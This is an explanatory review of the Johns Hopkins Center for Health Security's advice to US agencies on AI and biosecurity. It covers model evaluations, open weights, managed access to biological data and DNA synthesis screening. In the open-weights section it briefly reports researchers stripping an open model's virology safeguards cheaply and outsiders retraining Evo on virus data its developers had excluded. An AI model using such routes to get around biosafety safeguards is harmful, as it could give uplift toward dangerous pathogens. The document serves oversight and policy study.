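# The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's advice to the US government on AI and biosecurity

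## The Center's advice under Executive Order 14110

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (the Center) is a research and policy group at the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health. It has worked on epidemics and biological weapons for more than 25 years, and its staff includes scientists, physicians, lawyers and economists. Since late 2023 it has also advised the White House, federal agencies and Congress on artificial intelligence. Its main concern is that an AI model might help someone cause a pandemic, on purpose or by accident.

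A handful of people write most of the advice. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Center, and Anita Cicero, his deputy, signed its first filing on President Biden's AI order along with Jassi Pannu, Doni Bloomfield and Melissa Hopkins. Inglesby and Hopkins signed another a year later with Moritz Hanke and Alex Zhu. The first filing grew out of a meeting in late November 2023. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) reported that AI companies, executive branch officials and biosecurity experts attended and discussed what government and developers could do. The Center's *AIxBio* page now lists thirteen policy documents on AI and biology, dated from November 2023 to October 2025.

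Most of those documents answer a request for information (RFI) or a request for comment, which is a notice that an agency publishes with its questions and a deadline when it has to write guidance. Anyone may reply, and the replies are generally public. The agency then writes its guidance, often as a draft on which it invites another round of comments, and it has no duty to adopt any of the suggestions. The Center is also one of many commenters. One notice in 2024 drew 332 comments, according to NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report*. So a later government text that matches something the Center wanted does not by itself prove that the Center caused the match.

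### Two kinds of model

The filings deal with two kinds of AI model, which worry the Center for different reasons. Developers train large language models (LLMs), such as those behind chatbots, mainly on text. LLMs can explain methods and help users fix mistakes, so the Center fears that people without scientific training could use them to do harm that only specialists can do now.

A biological AI model is trained on biological data, such as gene or protein sequences, and can predict or design biological molecules. The Center's early filings call it a "biological design tool". Amateurs would struggle to operate one, but the Center worries that a skilled user could create something more dangerous than older methods would allow. Hanke, Hopkins and colleagues (2025), in *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, described these models as raising "the ceiling of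 harm". The risks compound if an LLM can help a novice use a biological AI model, and the Center has asked the government to test for this.

### What the order required

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that writes US technical standards and guidance, 270 days to write a generative AI companion to its AI Risk Management Framework and guidelines for testing "dual-use foundation models". In the same period, NIST had to start work on benchmarks for capabilities through which AI could cause harm, with cybersecurity and biosecurity as the order's two examples. NIST set up the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) to carry on much of this work. The resulting guidance was voluntary.

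The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model mattered a great deal to the Center. It covers a model that has at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), is useful across a wide range of contexts, and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. The first such task the order lists is making it substantially easier for non-experts to design or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Large LLMs easily fit the definition, but in 2023 almost no biological AI models did, because they were small and specialized.

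The order also set rules for buyers of synthetic DNA and required the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, to report on AI models that anyone can download.

### The filing of February 2, 2024

NIST published its questions in December 2023, and Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024), in *Response to RFI Related to NIST’s Assignments*, replied six weeks later. Their main request was for an order of priorities. NIST should first write guidance and tests aimed at two outcomes:

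- An AI system speeds up or simplifies the return of viruses with pandemic potential that are extinct or that now exist only in laboratories and repositories.
- An AI system enables, speeds up or simplifies the creation of new or enhanced biological agents that could start a pandemic.

The Center's advice covered animal and plant diseases, partly because farmers raise genetically similar crops and livestock in predictable settings, which may make it easier to model how a pathogen would behave there.

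They also told NIST that tests should measure whether a model gives its users more access to dangerous information or abilities than public sources already do. People in the field call this marginal risk, and measuring it keeps testers from flagging a model that only repeats textbook material. At a minimum, they wanted tests of whether a model reveals genetic information needed for new pandemic agents, and of whether it reduces the time, money or skill needed to make them. Pannu and colleagues acknowledged that much of the scientific information on extinct pandemic viruses is already public, so a model that repeats it adds little marginal risk on the first test. A model could add practical know-how, which is much harder to test than recall of facts.

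The Center's remaining request was that developers respond to a bad test result by holding back any model whose release would create dangerous new information, until they had changed the model or added guardrails that later training could not remove. The Center did not want every dangerous capability banned, because vaccine developers may need powerful biological AI models, including some with dual uses. It wanted NIST to explain how to weigh the benefits of such models and how to limit who gets access. The Center considered this guidance urgent because most leading AI companies had not publicly explained how they tested for biological risk or which threats they prioritized.

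### Why pandemics first

The ranking is based on how well an agent spreads. Harm from anthrax is mostly limited to the people an attacker manages to expose, while a transmissible virus spreads from person to person and can do damage out of all proportion to the attacker's means. Strains already in circulation are unlikely to cause a pandemic because people have some immunity to them. Pannu and colleagues singled out extinct and laboratory-held viruses because the population lacks that immunity, and new agents because there may also be no medical countermeasure. They did not dismiss anthrax, engineered bacteria or toxins, but thought that NIST had very little time and that guidance on these could come in later rounds.

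The historical record weighs against the Center's decision to put pandemic-level risks first. The best-known biological attack in the United States, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people with an agent that does not pass from person to person. Pannu and colleagues themselves noted that no one is known to have synthesized a pandemic-capable virus and caused an outbreak with it. It also seems plausible that an LLM's help to an untrained person would show up in small attacks before large ones, and a developer that tests only for pandemic-level risk could miss it.

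A rough calculation suggests that the ranking survives this objection, at least in part. COVID-19 has killed about seven million people by official counts. If a model added, for illustration, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a comparable event, the expected toll would be 7,000 deaths, or 1,400 times the toll of the 2001 anthrax attacks. Nobody knows the real probability, and if it is a thousand times smaller, the two tolls are roughly equal. Severity is a good reason to look at pandemics first, but it doesn't determine how much effort should be left for everything else.

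The promise of later rounds was the weaker part of the Center's case. Ranking items does little harm if the agency returns to the lower ones in a year or two, but the agency never had the chance because the order lasted less than fifteen months.

*A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the AI policy institute GovAI, argues that attention has gone mostly to deliberate misuse rather than accidents, while AI is likely to bring more people and more ambitious experiments into biology. It describes laboratory accidents as more frequent than some forms of misuse but usually less severe. The Center agrees about accidents more than its ranking might suggest. Its two outcomes concern what a model makes possible, whatever the user intends, and it later pressed NIST on accidents twice.

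### Open model weights

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that make it work. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model, alter it and run it privately. In its *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), sent in March, the Center asked NTIA to plan for future models rather than judge by those already available.

The Center reported that several small studies had found that people with access to a leading LLM were not significantly better at planning a biological attack than people with a search engine. It gave reasons not to be too reassured by these results. In OpenAI's study, experts using GPT-4 scored higher on accuracy on all five measures, though the differences were not statistically significant. No study had tested a model deliberately trained on relevant literature, or an LLM combined with a biological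 AI model. Machines were also doing a growing share of laboratory work, which makes a lack of hands-on skill less of a barrier.

Five non-significant gains are at most weak evidence of danger. The Center's point about reversibility was better supported. A developer cannot recall a model after publishing it, so a mistaken decision to publish is permanent. Researchers at MIT had removed an open model's safeguards on virology questions with about $200 worth of computing. The developers of Evo, an open biological AI model, left certain viruses out of its training data for safety, but within a month of its release outsiders had trained it further on data from a virus family.

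The Johns Hopkins Center asked the government only to consider mandatory limits where the risks of open access exceed the benefits, and to prepare narrow export controls on the weights of the most dangerous models. It said it was not yet proposing to impose such controls. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a technology policy think tank, opposed any limits. It told NTIA that restrictions on open models would fail to address the risk while slowing innovation and making the United States less competitive. It cited past disputes over encryption, where the government had tried to control software. The Johns Hopkins Center also saw that history as a warning, which is largely why it kept its own proposal narrow.

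In its July 2024 report, NTIA recommended no restrictions on open weights for the time being, and proposed that the government collect evidence and build the capacity to act if the risks grew. This was close to the Center's position on timing, but the Center wanted more preparation.

### The generative AI profile and AI 800-1

NIST's draft companion on generative AI had a risk category called "CBRN Information". In *NIST AI 6001, Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, filed in June 2024, the Center objected that this category was both too broad and too narrow. It would cover general facts about the anthrax bacterium, which add almost nothing to real-world risk, but not a robotic laboratory able to build a pathogen by itself, because the laboratory doesn't give anyone information. The Center proposed "CBRN Capabilities" instead, or a separate category for each of the four types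 of weapon. It also pointed out that the draft's recommended actions on CBRN information dealt only with training data, and asked for additional measures during training and after release.

NIST published the final text, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), in July. Its category "CBRN Information or Capabilities" was a substantive change, because the definition now covers help with design. The Center had also urged NIST to have organizations plan for future models, but NIST restricted the profile to risks with an existing evidence base and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. On biology, NIST concluded that LLMs had given minimal assistance beyond what a search engine provides.

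The U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI) issued two drafts of its guidance on misuse, AI 800-1. The first, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), covered only deliberate misuse and had no section on biology, but it already told developers to compare a model's help with the other resources an attacker could use. The Center had proposed this test in February.

The Center's main complaint in its September 2024 reply, *NIST AI 800-1, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, was that AISI had written with LLMs in mind. By then some biological AI models were large enough to meet the order's definition. The Center cited ESM3, a protein model whose largest version has 98 billion parameters. Chatbot tests check whether a novice can obtain what experts already know, but testing a biological AI model could itself produce dangerous new knowledge, and confirming the result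 might require a hazardous laboratory experiment. The Center therefore recommended safe substitute tests, such as checking whether a model can design something similar but harmless.

The second draft of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* appeared in January 2025 with a long appendix on chemical and biological misuse. The table compares the Center's requests on both documents with the versions that followed.

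| What the Center asked for | What the next version contained |
|---|---|
| "CBRN Capabilities" in place of "CBRN Information" | "CBRN Information or Capabilities" |
| Separate categories for the four types of weapon | One category, as before |
| Pandemic-level risks first | Extra weight on transmissible agents, alongside other chemical and biological threats |
| Safe stand-in tests | Included, with harmless viral substitutes as an example |
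| Explicit coverage of large biological AI models | No explicit coverage; a note that specialized models need other kinds of measurement |
| Guidance on accidents | Still out of scope, apart from one optional suggestion in the appendix |

AISI arguably improved on the Center's advice about priorities. It told developers to rank threats by how severe the harm would be, how much the model adds to what an attacker could do without it, and how likely the model is to overcome the barriers to an attack. In judging severity, AISI gives particular weight to transmissible agents, but its scenarios also include the release of a non-transmissible agent in a crowded place. This partly answers the objection about smaller attacks.

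The Center's influence is hard to isolate because NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* credited feedback from more than 70 experts in industry, universities and civil society. The requests that NIST left aside are easier to interpret, since they would have extended the guidance beyond LLMs and beyond deliberate misuse, and AISI had by then opened a separate inquiry into biological AI models.

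Hanke and colleagues replied on March 15, 2025. They praised the appendix and repeated the request about biological AI models. They wanted developers to measure whether safeguards work, for instance by giving groups in the same study versions of a model with different safeguards. They also asked AISI to discourage developers much more firmly from running tests with dangerous transmissible agents. AISI had written only that organizations "typically find it valuable" to use safe substitutes. They expected well-meaning users to cause a significant share of harm because such users far outnumber malicious ones.

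### After the revocation

President Trump had revoked the order before that reply, on January 20, 2025, five days after the second draft came out. The revocation ended the deadlines and assignments that had required NIST to do the work, but the published guidance remained. AISI had also based the draft on the National AI Initiative Act and a national security memorandum of October 2024, and the comment period continued until its March deadline. In March 2026, NIST's website still presented the second draft as the current version.

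In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". The department described CAISI as industry's main point of contact in government for testing AI models. CAISI still covered biosecurity, along with cybersecurity and chemical weapons.

### Does the 2024 premise still hold?

Pannu and colleagues had written that public information suggested existing LLMs "may not assist in bioweapons planning today". They based their case for acting on how fast the models were improving.

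That premise is out of date. In January 2025 the U.S. AI Safety Institute wrote that leading models often matched human experts on tasks simpler than actual misuse, which limited the value of such tests in some scenarios. It made exceptions, notably for the design of agents. Two months later Hanke and colleagues warned that reviving extinct pathogens was the more achievable danger with existing LLMs, because it does not require a sophisticated biological AI model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would meaningfully help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July. Neither company said it had proof of such help, and models have improved a great deal since.

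How much this help matters in practice is far less certain. An attack requires materials, equipment and a series of steps that must all work, and written questions test only some of these. Turner's *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026) introduces a review that is largely about the gap between what biosecurity tests measure and an estimate of real-world risk. The tests are also hard to compare. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found that developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, and the Center had told NIST much the same in September 2024. In *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) argues that voluntary safeguards are no longer enough and that the government should decide in advance which warning signs will trigger action.

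## Government evaluation of biological AI models and control of their data

AISI issued a request for information on "chem-bio AI models" on October 4, 2024, with responses due by December 3. It wanted advice on benchmarks, testing tools and ways to reduce misuse, according to FedScoop's *NIST narrows in on risks related to chem-bio AI models*.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security submitted its *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024) on the last day of the comment period. The 32-page response is the Center's longest filing, and its recommendations concern only biological AI models.

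AISI's definition of a chem-bio model covered a range of systems, from protein design tools to automated laboratories. The Center largely accepted this broad definition and asked AISI to drop the word "novel" from it, because it is hard to tell whether a generated sequence is new. But the Center didn't expect every model covered to need safety measures. Hundreds of biological AI models, perhaps thousands, were publicly available, compared with dozens of major LLMs, so AISI needed a way to choose which ones to examine.

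### Which models to examine

The Center proposed that a model should get a risk review or a test before release if it meets any of these conditions:

- The developer claims that the model has a capability of concern, meaning that it can do something that could contribute to a pandemic-level harm.
- The developer trained the model on highly sensitive biological data, the small part of biological data that could give a model such a capability.
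- Training took more than 10²³ computing operations.

The computing threshold came from Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report models trained with more than 10²³ operations if the training data was mainly biological sequences, and more than 10²⁶ for other models. The Center wanted the government to revise the threshold regularly because better chips and algorithms will produce the same abilities with less computing.

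Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences and released in February 2025, would qualify on computing alone, even though its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. According to Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, its training took 2.25×10²⁴ operations, 22.5 times the limit.

Suppose a university laboratory uses 10²¹ operations to train a small model on measurements of how a potential pandemic virus escapes immunity. That is a hundredth of the limit, so the computing rule does not cover the model. If the laboratory makes no claims about what the model can do, only the rule on sensitive data applies. The Center had such cases in mind when it warned AISI not to rely on computing alone, because the most dangerous biological models may not be the largest.

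The rule about claims is the easiest to avoid, since a developer can escape review by keeping quiet about what its model can do. Most academics, however, have an incentive to make such claims because they publish papers about their models' abilities. The rule on sensitive data also depends on developers' honesty unless someone can check the training set. Computing is relatively easy to measure, but it is only a rough indicator of how dangerous a model is.

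### Where the capabilities of concern came from

The Center started from laboratory policy. US officials and scientists had spent years working out which experiments on pathogens could do serious harm through misuse or accident. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, June 2024) took seven categories from that work and matched each with capabilities AI might develop. Broadly, the categories are making an agent more harmful, overcoming immunity, resisting treatment or detection, spreading or surviving more easily, infecting new hosts, making a population more susceptible, and bringing back an extinct agent.

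Experts in AI, biology, public health and biosecurity also met in 2024 and agreed on a list of narrower capabilities that worried them most. For this list, the Center's filing cites *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*, a 2024 comment in *Nature* by Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues. The journal version of the June preprint, *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, followed in May 2025. It reported that researchers had fully realized and validated only one of its example capabilities, which concerned evading immunity.

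The Center wanted tests of biological AI models to be organized around the models' capabilities rather than a list of dangerous pathogens. A list is easy to follow, but it can't include an organism that nobody has made yet.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) answered AISI on the same day and was less sure that anyone could list the right capabilities. Batalis and Venkatram (2024), in *RFI Response*, wrote that biological risk is hard to define, so it was still unclear what questions the tests should answer.

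It is also unclear how close the worst capabilities are. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) judged that designing a transmissible agent is more complicated than designing a toxic molecule. Researchers have since used AI to help design complete, working genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. This is an advance on designing single proteins, but Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* points out that it does not show that AI can design a pandemic virus.

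### The tests the Center wants

The Center asked AISI to develop a standard suite of tests for capabilities of concern, so that developers would not each have to invent their own. It also wanted methods for checking whether safeguards work, and tools that can detect highly sensitive data in a training set. The tools would let the government verify a developer's claim to have left such data out.

Testers usually examine LLMs by asking them questions, but many biological models produce sequences or structures instead of sentences. The Center proposed reusing the benchmarks that developers already use to measure performance. One of these, ProteinGym, contains 217 sets of laboratory measurements of how mutations affect proteins. The model predicts the effect of each mutation, and the tester compares the prediction with the measurement. If the proteins come from viruses, the score indicates how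 well the model predicts the effects of viral mutations.

The developers of ESM3, a large protein model, had already used this method. They compared a version trained on potentially concerning viral sequences with a version trained without them. Excluding the sequences made the model worse on viral proteins but did not unduly harm its predictions for other proteins.

The attraction is mostly practical, since the measurements already exist and developers know the tests and want good scores anyway. Jassi Pannu of the Center later provided the safety evaluation for Evo 2, which also used ProteinGym.

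CSET's reply contains a good objection to this approach. The physics of protein stability is the same for research proteins, medicines and toxins, so a model that can stabilize the first two can also stabilize toxins. And a model that fails a harmful task may just be a bad model. The ESM3 comparison avoids part of this problem by scoring viral proteins separately from others, but it doesn't help with abilities such as improving stability, which are useful for almost any protein.

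In November 2024, the Center advised the Department of Energy to decide before testing a model which results would trigger which safeguards, but it didn't suggest any numerical thresholds.

#### Harmless stand-ins

The Center had already asked NIST for safe substitute tests, because probing a biological model could produce dangerous new knowledge. In December it gave further reasons. A tester may not be able to tell from a sequence alone whether a design is dangerous, and software that predicts the danger could help someone make the design more dangerous. Other countries might also mistake testing by the US government for weapons research.

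The Center recommended running tests on harmless microbes and keeping the detailed results confidential. It wanted adversarial testers to focus on whether they could get past safeguards. Tests on harmless microbes are informative only if success with them predicts success with dangerous ones, and researchers would have to establish this without running the dangerous test.

#### Trials with people

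In a human uplift trial, one group attempts a task with an AI model and another attempts it with only the internet. The Center thought such trials suit LLMs, where the worry is that more people will gain access to existing knowledge. With biological models, the Center worried more about new knowledge, and it was unclear what tools the comparison group should have.

Batalis and Venkatram considered studies of people using biological models more useful, for instance to learn what expertise a user needs. They also warned that such studies are noisy. In one trial on planning a biological attack, differences in the participants' expertise probably affected the results more than whether they had an LLM.

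The Center's position made sense for a biological model used alone, but such use is becoming less typical. Microsoft researchers had already shown that GPT-4 could give step-by-step instructions for using Rosetta, a protein design tool. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an industry brief, warns that AI systems can now reduce the expertise users need by choosing tools, fixing problems and running the tools themselves. A trial that gives people both an AI agent and a biological model would test this risk directly. The Center did ask for tests of how much LLMs help people use biological models and, more generally, of models in combination.

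Nobody can test every combination of models and laboratory robots. With 300 models, there are 44,850 possible pairs of models alone. The Center acknowledged the burden of testing and recommended research into which combinations could produce a capability of concern.

### Review, access and outside testers

Because testing so many finished models is difficult, the Center also proposed reviewing some models before developers build them. Developers would submit an assessment of risks and benefits and a plan to reduce the risks. A panel of biosecurity and AI experts would review both with the funding agency and could refuse approval. The Center adapted this proposal from US policy on dangerous pathogen research. That policy covered only federally funded work, so the Center wanted private funders to require the same review.

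Early review saves money when the panel rejects a model. But the panel would have to judge a model by the capabilities its developer can reasonably anticipate, which is much easier for a model with a narrow purpose than for a general one. The Center has kept working on the idea, and its *Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology* page lists a 2026 paper on "upstream risk-benefit reviews".

The Center recommended managed access for finished models that have a capability of concern or that someone could readily modify to have one. The developer would keep the weights private and let vetted users work with the model under set conditions. Vetting could range from simple registration to strict proof of identity, depending on the model's risks and benefits. Managed access also lets the developer watch for misuse and tighten the rules later.

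This would be a large change for the models it covered. The Center's preliminary analysis found that most biological AI models had open weights, and that the vast majority of developers neither discussed nor took any measures against biosecurity risks. Openness lets other scientists check, improve and use a model without asking permission, and lets a small laboratory build on work it could not afford to repeat. The Center thought most biological models should stay open and expected only a small minority to need managed access.

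Even so, someone has to decide who counts as a legitimate researcher. A student at a little-known university could have more trouble proving it than an employee of a large drug company. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a January 2026 report from the biosecurity group NTI|bio, tries to address this problem. According to *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), the framework links access to a tool's risk and balances security against fair access for legitimate researchers.

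Academic developers would also need help with testing. Many have little money for it and may know little about biosecurity, and some may fear that a bad result will stigmatize their work. The Center suggested that federal grants include extra money for outside evaluators. NIST would write guidance for these evaluators, and developers could trust those who followed it, but the guarantee would be weak because AISI wouldn't verify that they did. The Center said that a system of approved evaluators would be better if AISI had the power to create one.

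AISI's guidance was voluntary. In *AI and biosecurity* (2024), an article in *Science*, people at the Center had already called for legislation and mandatory rules for advanced biological models. According to TIME, the article pointed out that society does not rely on voluntary commitments alone when laboratories work with live Ebola virus.

### Does leaving data out work?

The Center praised the developers of Evo for leaving virus data out of its training data, but told AISI that the evidence for this safeguard was mixed. The ESM3 comparison supported it. However, a study of OpenFold, which predicts protein structures, found that removing broad categories of protein shapes from the training data had little effect on how well the model predicted them.

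Later work on Evo 2 strengthened the case that virus data matter. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues report in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) that the original model performed poorly at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses that infect humans. After researchers trained it further on sequences from such viruses, it became better at modeling related sequences it had not seen and at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity.

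Leaving data out of training can remove an ability from a model, but others may be able to restore it if they have both the weights and the data. Omission is therefore a fairly weak safeguard for an open model, and a stronger one when the developer also controls access to the model. The risk that others could restore the ability is also a reason to control the data themselves.

CSET opposed relying on data restrictions. Batalis and Venkatram accepted that officials might define a small set of high-risk data, but expected any broader definition to be subjective and imprecise. They warned that gaps in the training data could leave a model unable to recognize the molecules it should avoid. They preferred to improve biological databases through common standards, partly because the United States competes with China in this field.

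The ESM3 result suggests that restricting the data could do little harm to most users. It would mainly affect people who study viruses, including those who design vaccines, which is a good reason to give them a way to get the data, as the Center proposed.

### From the Energy Department filing to the 2026 data levels

The Center had set out its data proposal three weeks before it wrote to AISI. The Department of Energy was planning to train large scientific models using the data and computers of its 17 national laboratories, and asked how it should manage the data. In *Response to DOE RFI on the Frontiers in AI for Science*, Hanke, Hopkins and Cicero (2024) replied on November 11 that the department should share most biological data openly and control access to the highly sensitive data.

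Hanke and colleagues defined data as highly sensitive only if they meet two conditions. The data must concern a pathogen that could cause a pandemic or that someone could modify to do so. They must also relate to properties such as how the pathogen spreads, causes disease or escapes immunity, or to evading synthesis screening. Researchers with a legitimate need could apply for access. Hanke and colleagues also asked the department not to develop models likely to create pandemic-level risks unless a formal review found that the benefits outweighed the risks, and to keep any such model private.

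The Center repeated the definition to AISI but added that it might be too narrow. The Evo 2 experiment suggests this worry was justified, because the extra training used virus sequences, and a sequence with no information about what it does would not clearly meet the definition.

The proposal became more detailed after a conference marking 50 years since the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where scientists discussed the risks of recombinant DNA. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) described how more than 100 researchers endorsed a call to keep AI from being used for harm. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that the group had endorsed a framework for governing data. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues give a narrower account in their workshop paper, in which the researchers endorsed data controls and their own team then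 introduced five Biosecurity Data Levels to help design them.

| Level | What it covers, in broad terms |
|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data, with no restrictions |
| 1 | General sequence and structure data on viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other complex organisms |
| 2 | Data on how viruses that could cause animal pandemics survive, avoid detection and move between hosts |
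| 3 | Data on how viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease and resist immunity or treatment |
| 4 | Data on variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than the known natural forms |

Level 1 includes the bare sequences that the 2024 definition did not clearly cover. To use the most sensitive data, researchers would send their code to a secure computing environment and receive only results that had passed a check. Health researchers already work this way with patient records, although not to train large AI models.

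The levels apply to new data, because officials can't recall what is already public. US rules on dangerous pathogens control who may possess the organisms, but not who may see their genetic sequences. Judd (2026) notes that many of these sequences remain in public databases such as GenBank. The value of the scheme therefore depends on how much future data will add to what anyone can already download. It could add a lot, because measurements of the effects of viral mutations are much scarcer than sequences. But some models use sequences alone to predict how well viruses will do, and Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues accept that they would have to revise the levels if this approach works well enough.

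They also argue that data controls could help open science, because developers have less reason to withhold a model if the data needed to make it dangerous are hard to get. Their proposal would lift restrictions on data about pathogens that are causing a significant outbreak, when fast sharing matters most. Officials would need to do this within days, just when the data are also most useful to someone who wants to do harm.

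### What the government has taken up

Only the computing threshold, among the Center's three conditions, was already federal policy, and the duty to report models above it ended when President Trump revoked the order. AISI recommended harmless stand-in tests in its second draft on misuse. When Pannu and colleagues published their journal article in May 2025, neither the US nor the UK government had released standard methods for biosecurity evaluation.

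The AI Action Plan of July 2025 put CAISI in charge of evaluating frontier AI systems for national security risks, including biological ones. Most of these systems are LLMs, but Hopkins argued that a very small number of biological models pose comparable risks. It said CAISI should choose these models by their training data, computing, generality and similar factors, and offer to test them. Hopkins had made a similar proposal in December 2024, but this testing would depend on voluntary agreements with developers.

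The plan called for quality standards for biological data used in AI training, and for secure computing environments at the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation for work with restricted federal data. These environments could also hold sensitive pathogen data. Hopkins asked CAISI to identify the datasets that could enable pandemic-level risks and to make managed access to them a condition of federal funding. The White House has since started the Genesis Mission, which aims to train AI systems on very large scientific datasets, so the government's choices about which data to release matter more now than when Hopkins first wrote to the Department of Energy.

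## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A design on a computer cannot infect anyone until somebody makes the DNA or RNA it describes. Laboratories usually order these molecules from a company, although some now make DNA on site with a benchtop synthesizer. Synthesis screening means suppliers check what a customer has ordered and who the customer is. In *Response to AI Action Plan Request for Comment*, Hopkins, Cicero and Inglesby (2025) pointed out that someone who has misused an AI model still needs physical materials to carry out an attack, and called screening "one of the last lines of defense".

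The concern predates modern AI. In 2006 a journalist at *The Guardian* bought a small fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier. The fragment could not have produced a virus, but the purchase exposed gaps in the checks. The federal government first issued guidance in 2010, as a voluntary best practice (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). Many American suppliers screen anyway, often under a shared protocol from their trade group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. But screening costs money, so suppliers that screen can be undercut by companies that skip it.

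In February 2024, the Center told NIST that screening was not enough without also evaluating the AI models. Screening tools mostly look for sequences already known to be dangerous, and a biological AI model might design a dangerous sequence that is not on any list. Evaluation could find that ability before the model is released. Screening still offers some protection when a developer has not tested a model or has already published its weights.

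### How the Framework worked

Executive Order 14110 used federal research money to make screening more common. In April 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published the Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. Agencies that fund life sciences research then had to make funding conditional on recipients buying synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines only from suppliers that followed the Framework. Suppliers attested to their own compliance, and the government did not check it.

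*A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* summarizes the two stages of the rules. The first was due to take effect on April 26, 2025, six months later than planned. Suppliers would compare any order of at least 200 nucleotides (the units that make up DNA and RNA) with sequences from pathogens and toxins that the US government already regulates. If an order matched, they would check whether the customer had a legitimate use for it.

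The second stage, planned for October 13, 2026, would lower the minimum length to 50 nucleotides. Suppliers would also check whether a customer could join separately ordered pieces into something dangerous, and try to detect harmful sequences not on the regulated list. Manufacturers of benchtop machines would have to build screening into them.

### What the Center saw at the Information Hub

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) launched its Gene Synthesis Screening Information Hub that September to help suppliers and customers comply. The website offers fact sheets, a list of screening tools, and a list of suppliers that have attested to following the Framework.

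After President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the Hub received many questions about whether the Framework still applied. Hopkins and colleagues reported that many suppliers had wanted to join the list before the government postponed the first deadline. They expected that the uncertainty had since slowed sign-ups, but gave no figures.

Other questions also had no official answer, such as whether a laboratory with both federal and private money could use the private money to buy from a supplier that had not attested. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Frequently Asked Questions* told customers to expect more clarity after the April deadline and suggested that they buy from attesting suppliers whichever money they used.

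In its March 2025 submission on the AI Action Plan, the Center asked the administration to preserve and reaffirm the Framework, extend the deadline by a couple of months, and ask suppliers and customers what guidance they needed. The Center wanted more screening, but it asked for a delay because suppliers had had little reason to prepare for a rule that might no longer exist. It also feared that without clear direction, agencies would leave the stricter 2026 requirements out of their funding terms.

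Hopkins and colleagues also made a commercial case for screening. They wrote that American companies that screen lead the market, and that almost all the firms that sell screening services are based in the United States. The companies' market lead is weak evidence that screening helps a business, since market leaders may screen because they can best afford it.

### The replacement, fifteen months late

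President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on May 5, 2025, nine days after the Framework's deadline. The order gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the Framework. It also called for enforcement and for steps to extend screening beyond federally funded research. It didn't explicitly rescind the existing Framework, so suppliers had a rule that was still formally in place but about to change.

In July the AI Action Plan repeated the demand for enforcement and said the government should not rely on voluntary attestation. Hopkins called the screening provision one of the Center's main recommendations for the plan. The replacement was due at the start of August 2025 but did not appear. In June 2026, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the federal health preparedness agency, still described it as forthcoming. The October 2026 date for the Framework's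 second stage also passed.

The White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on November 5, 2026. It takes effect in phases and will be fully in force in October 2027. The table's account of the policy comes from *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two biosecurity specialists at the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI).

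| | 2024 Framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers covered | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | The same |
| Proof that a supplier screens | The supplier's own statement | Certification, with a screening tool that NIST has verified |
| Shortest order screened | 200 nucleotides, then 50 from October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Benchtop machines | Built-in screening from October 2026 | The machine must refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use |
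| Penalties | Left to the terms of each agency's funding | Immediate loss of funding and up to five years' ineligibility |

Suppliers must also verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test suppliers and screening tools by trying to get past them. Compliance falls under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

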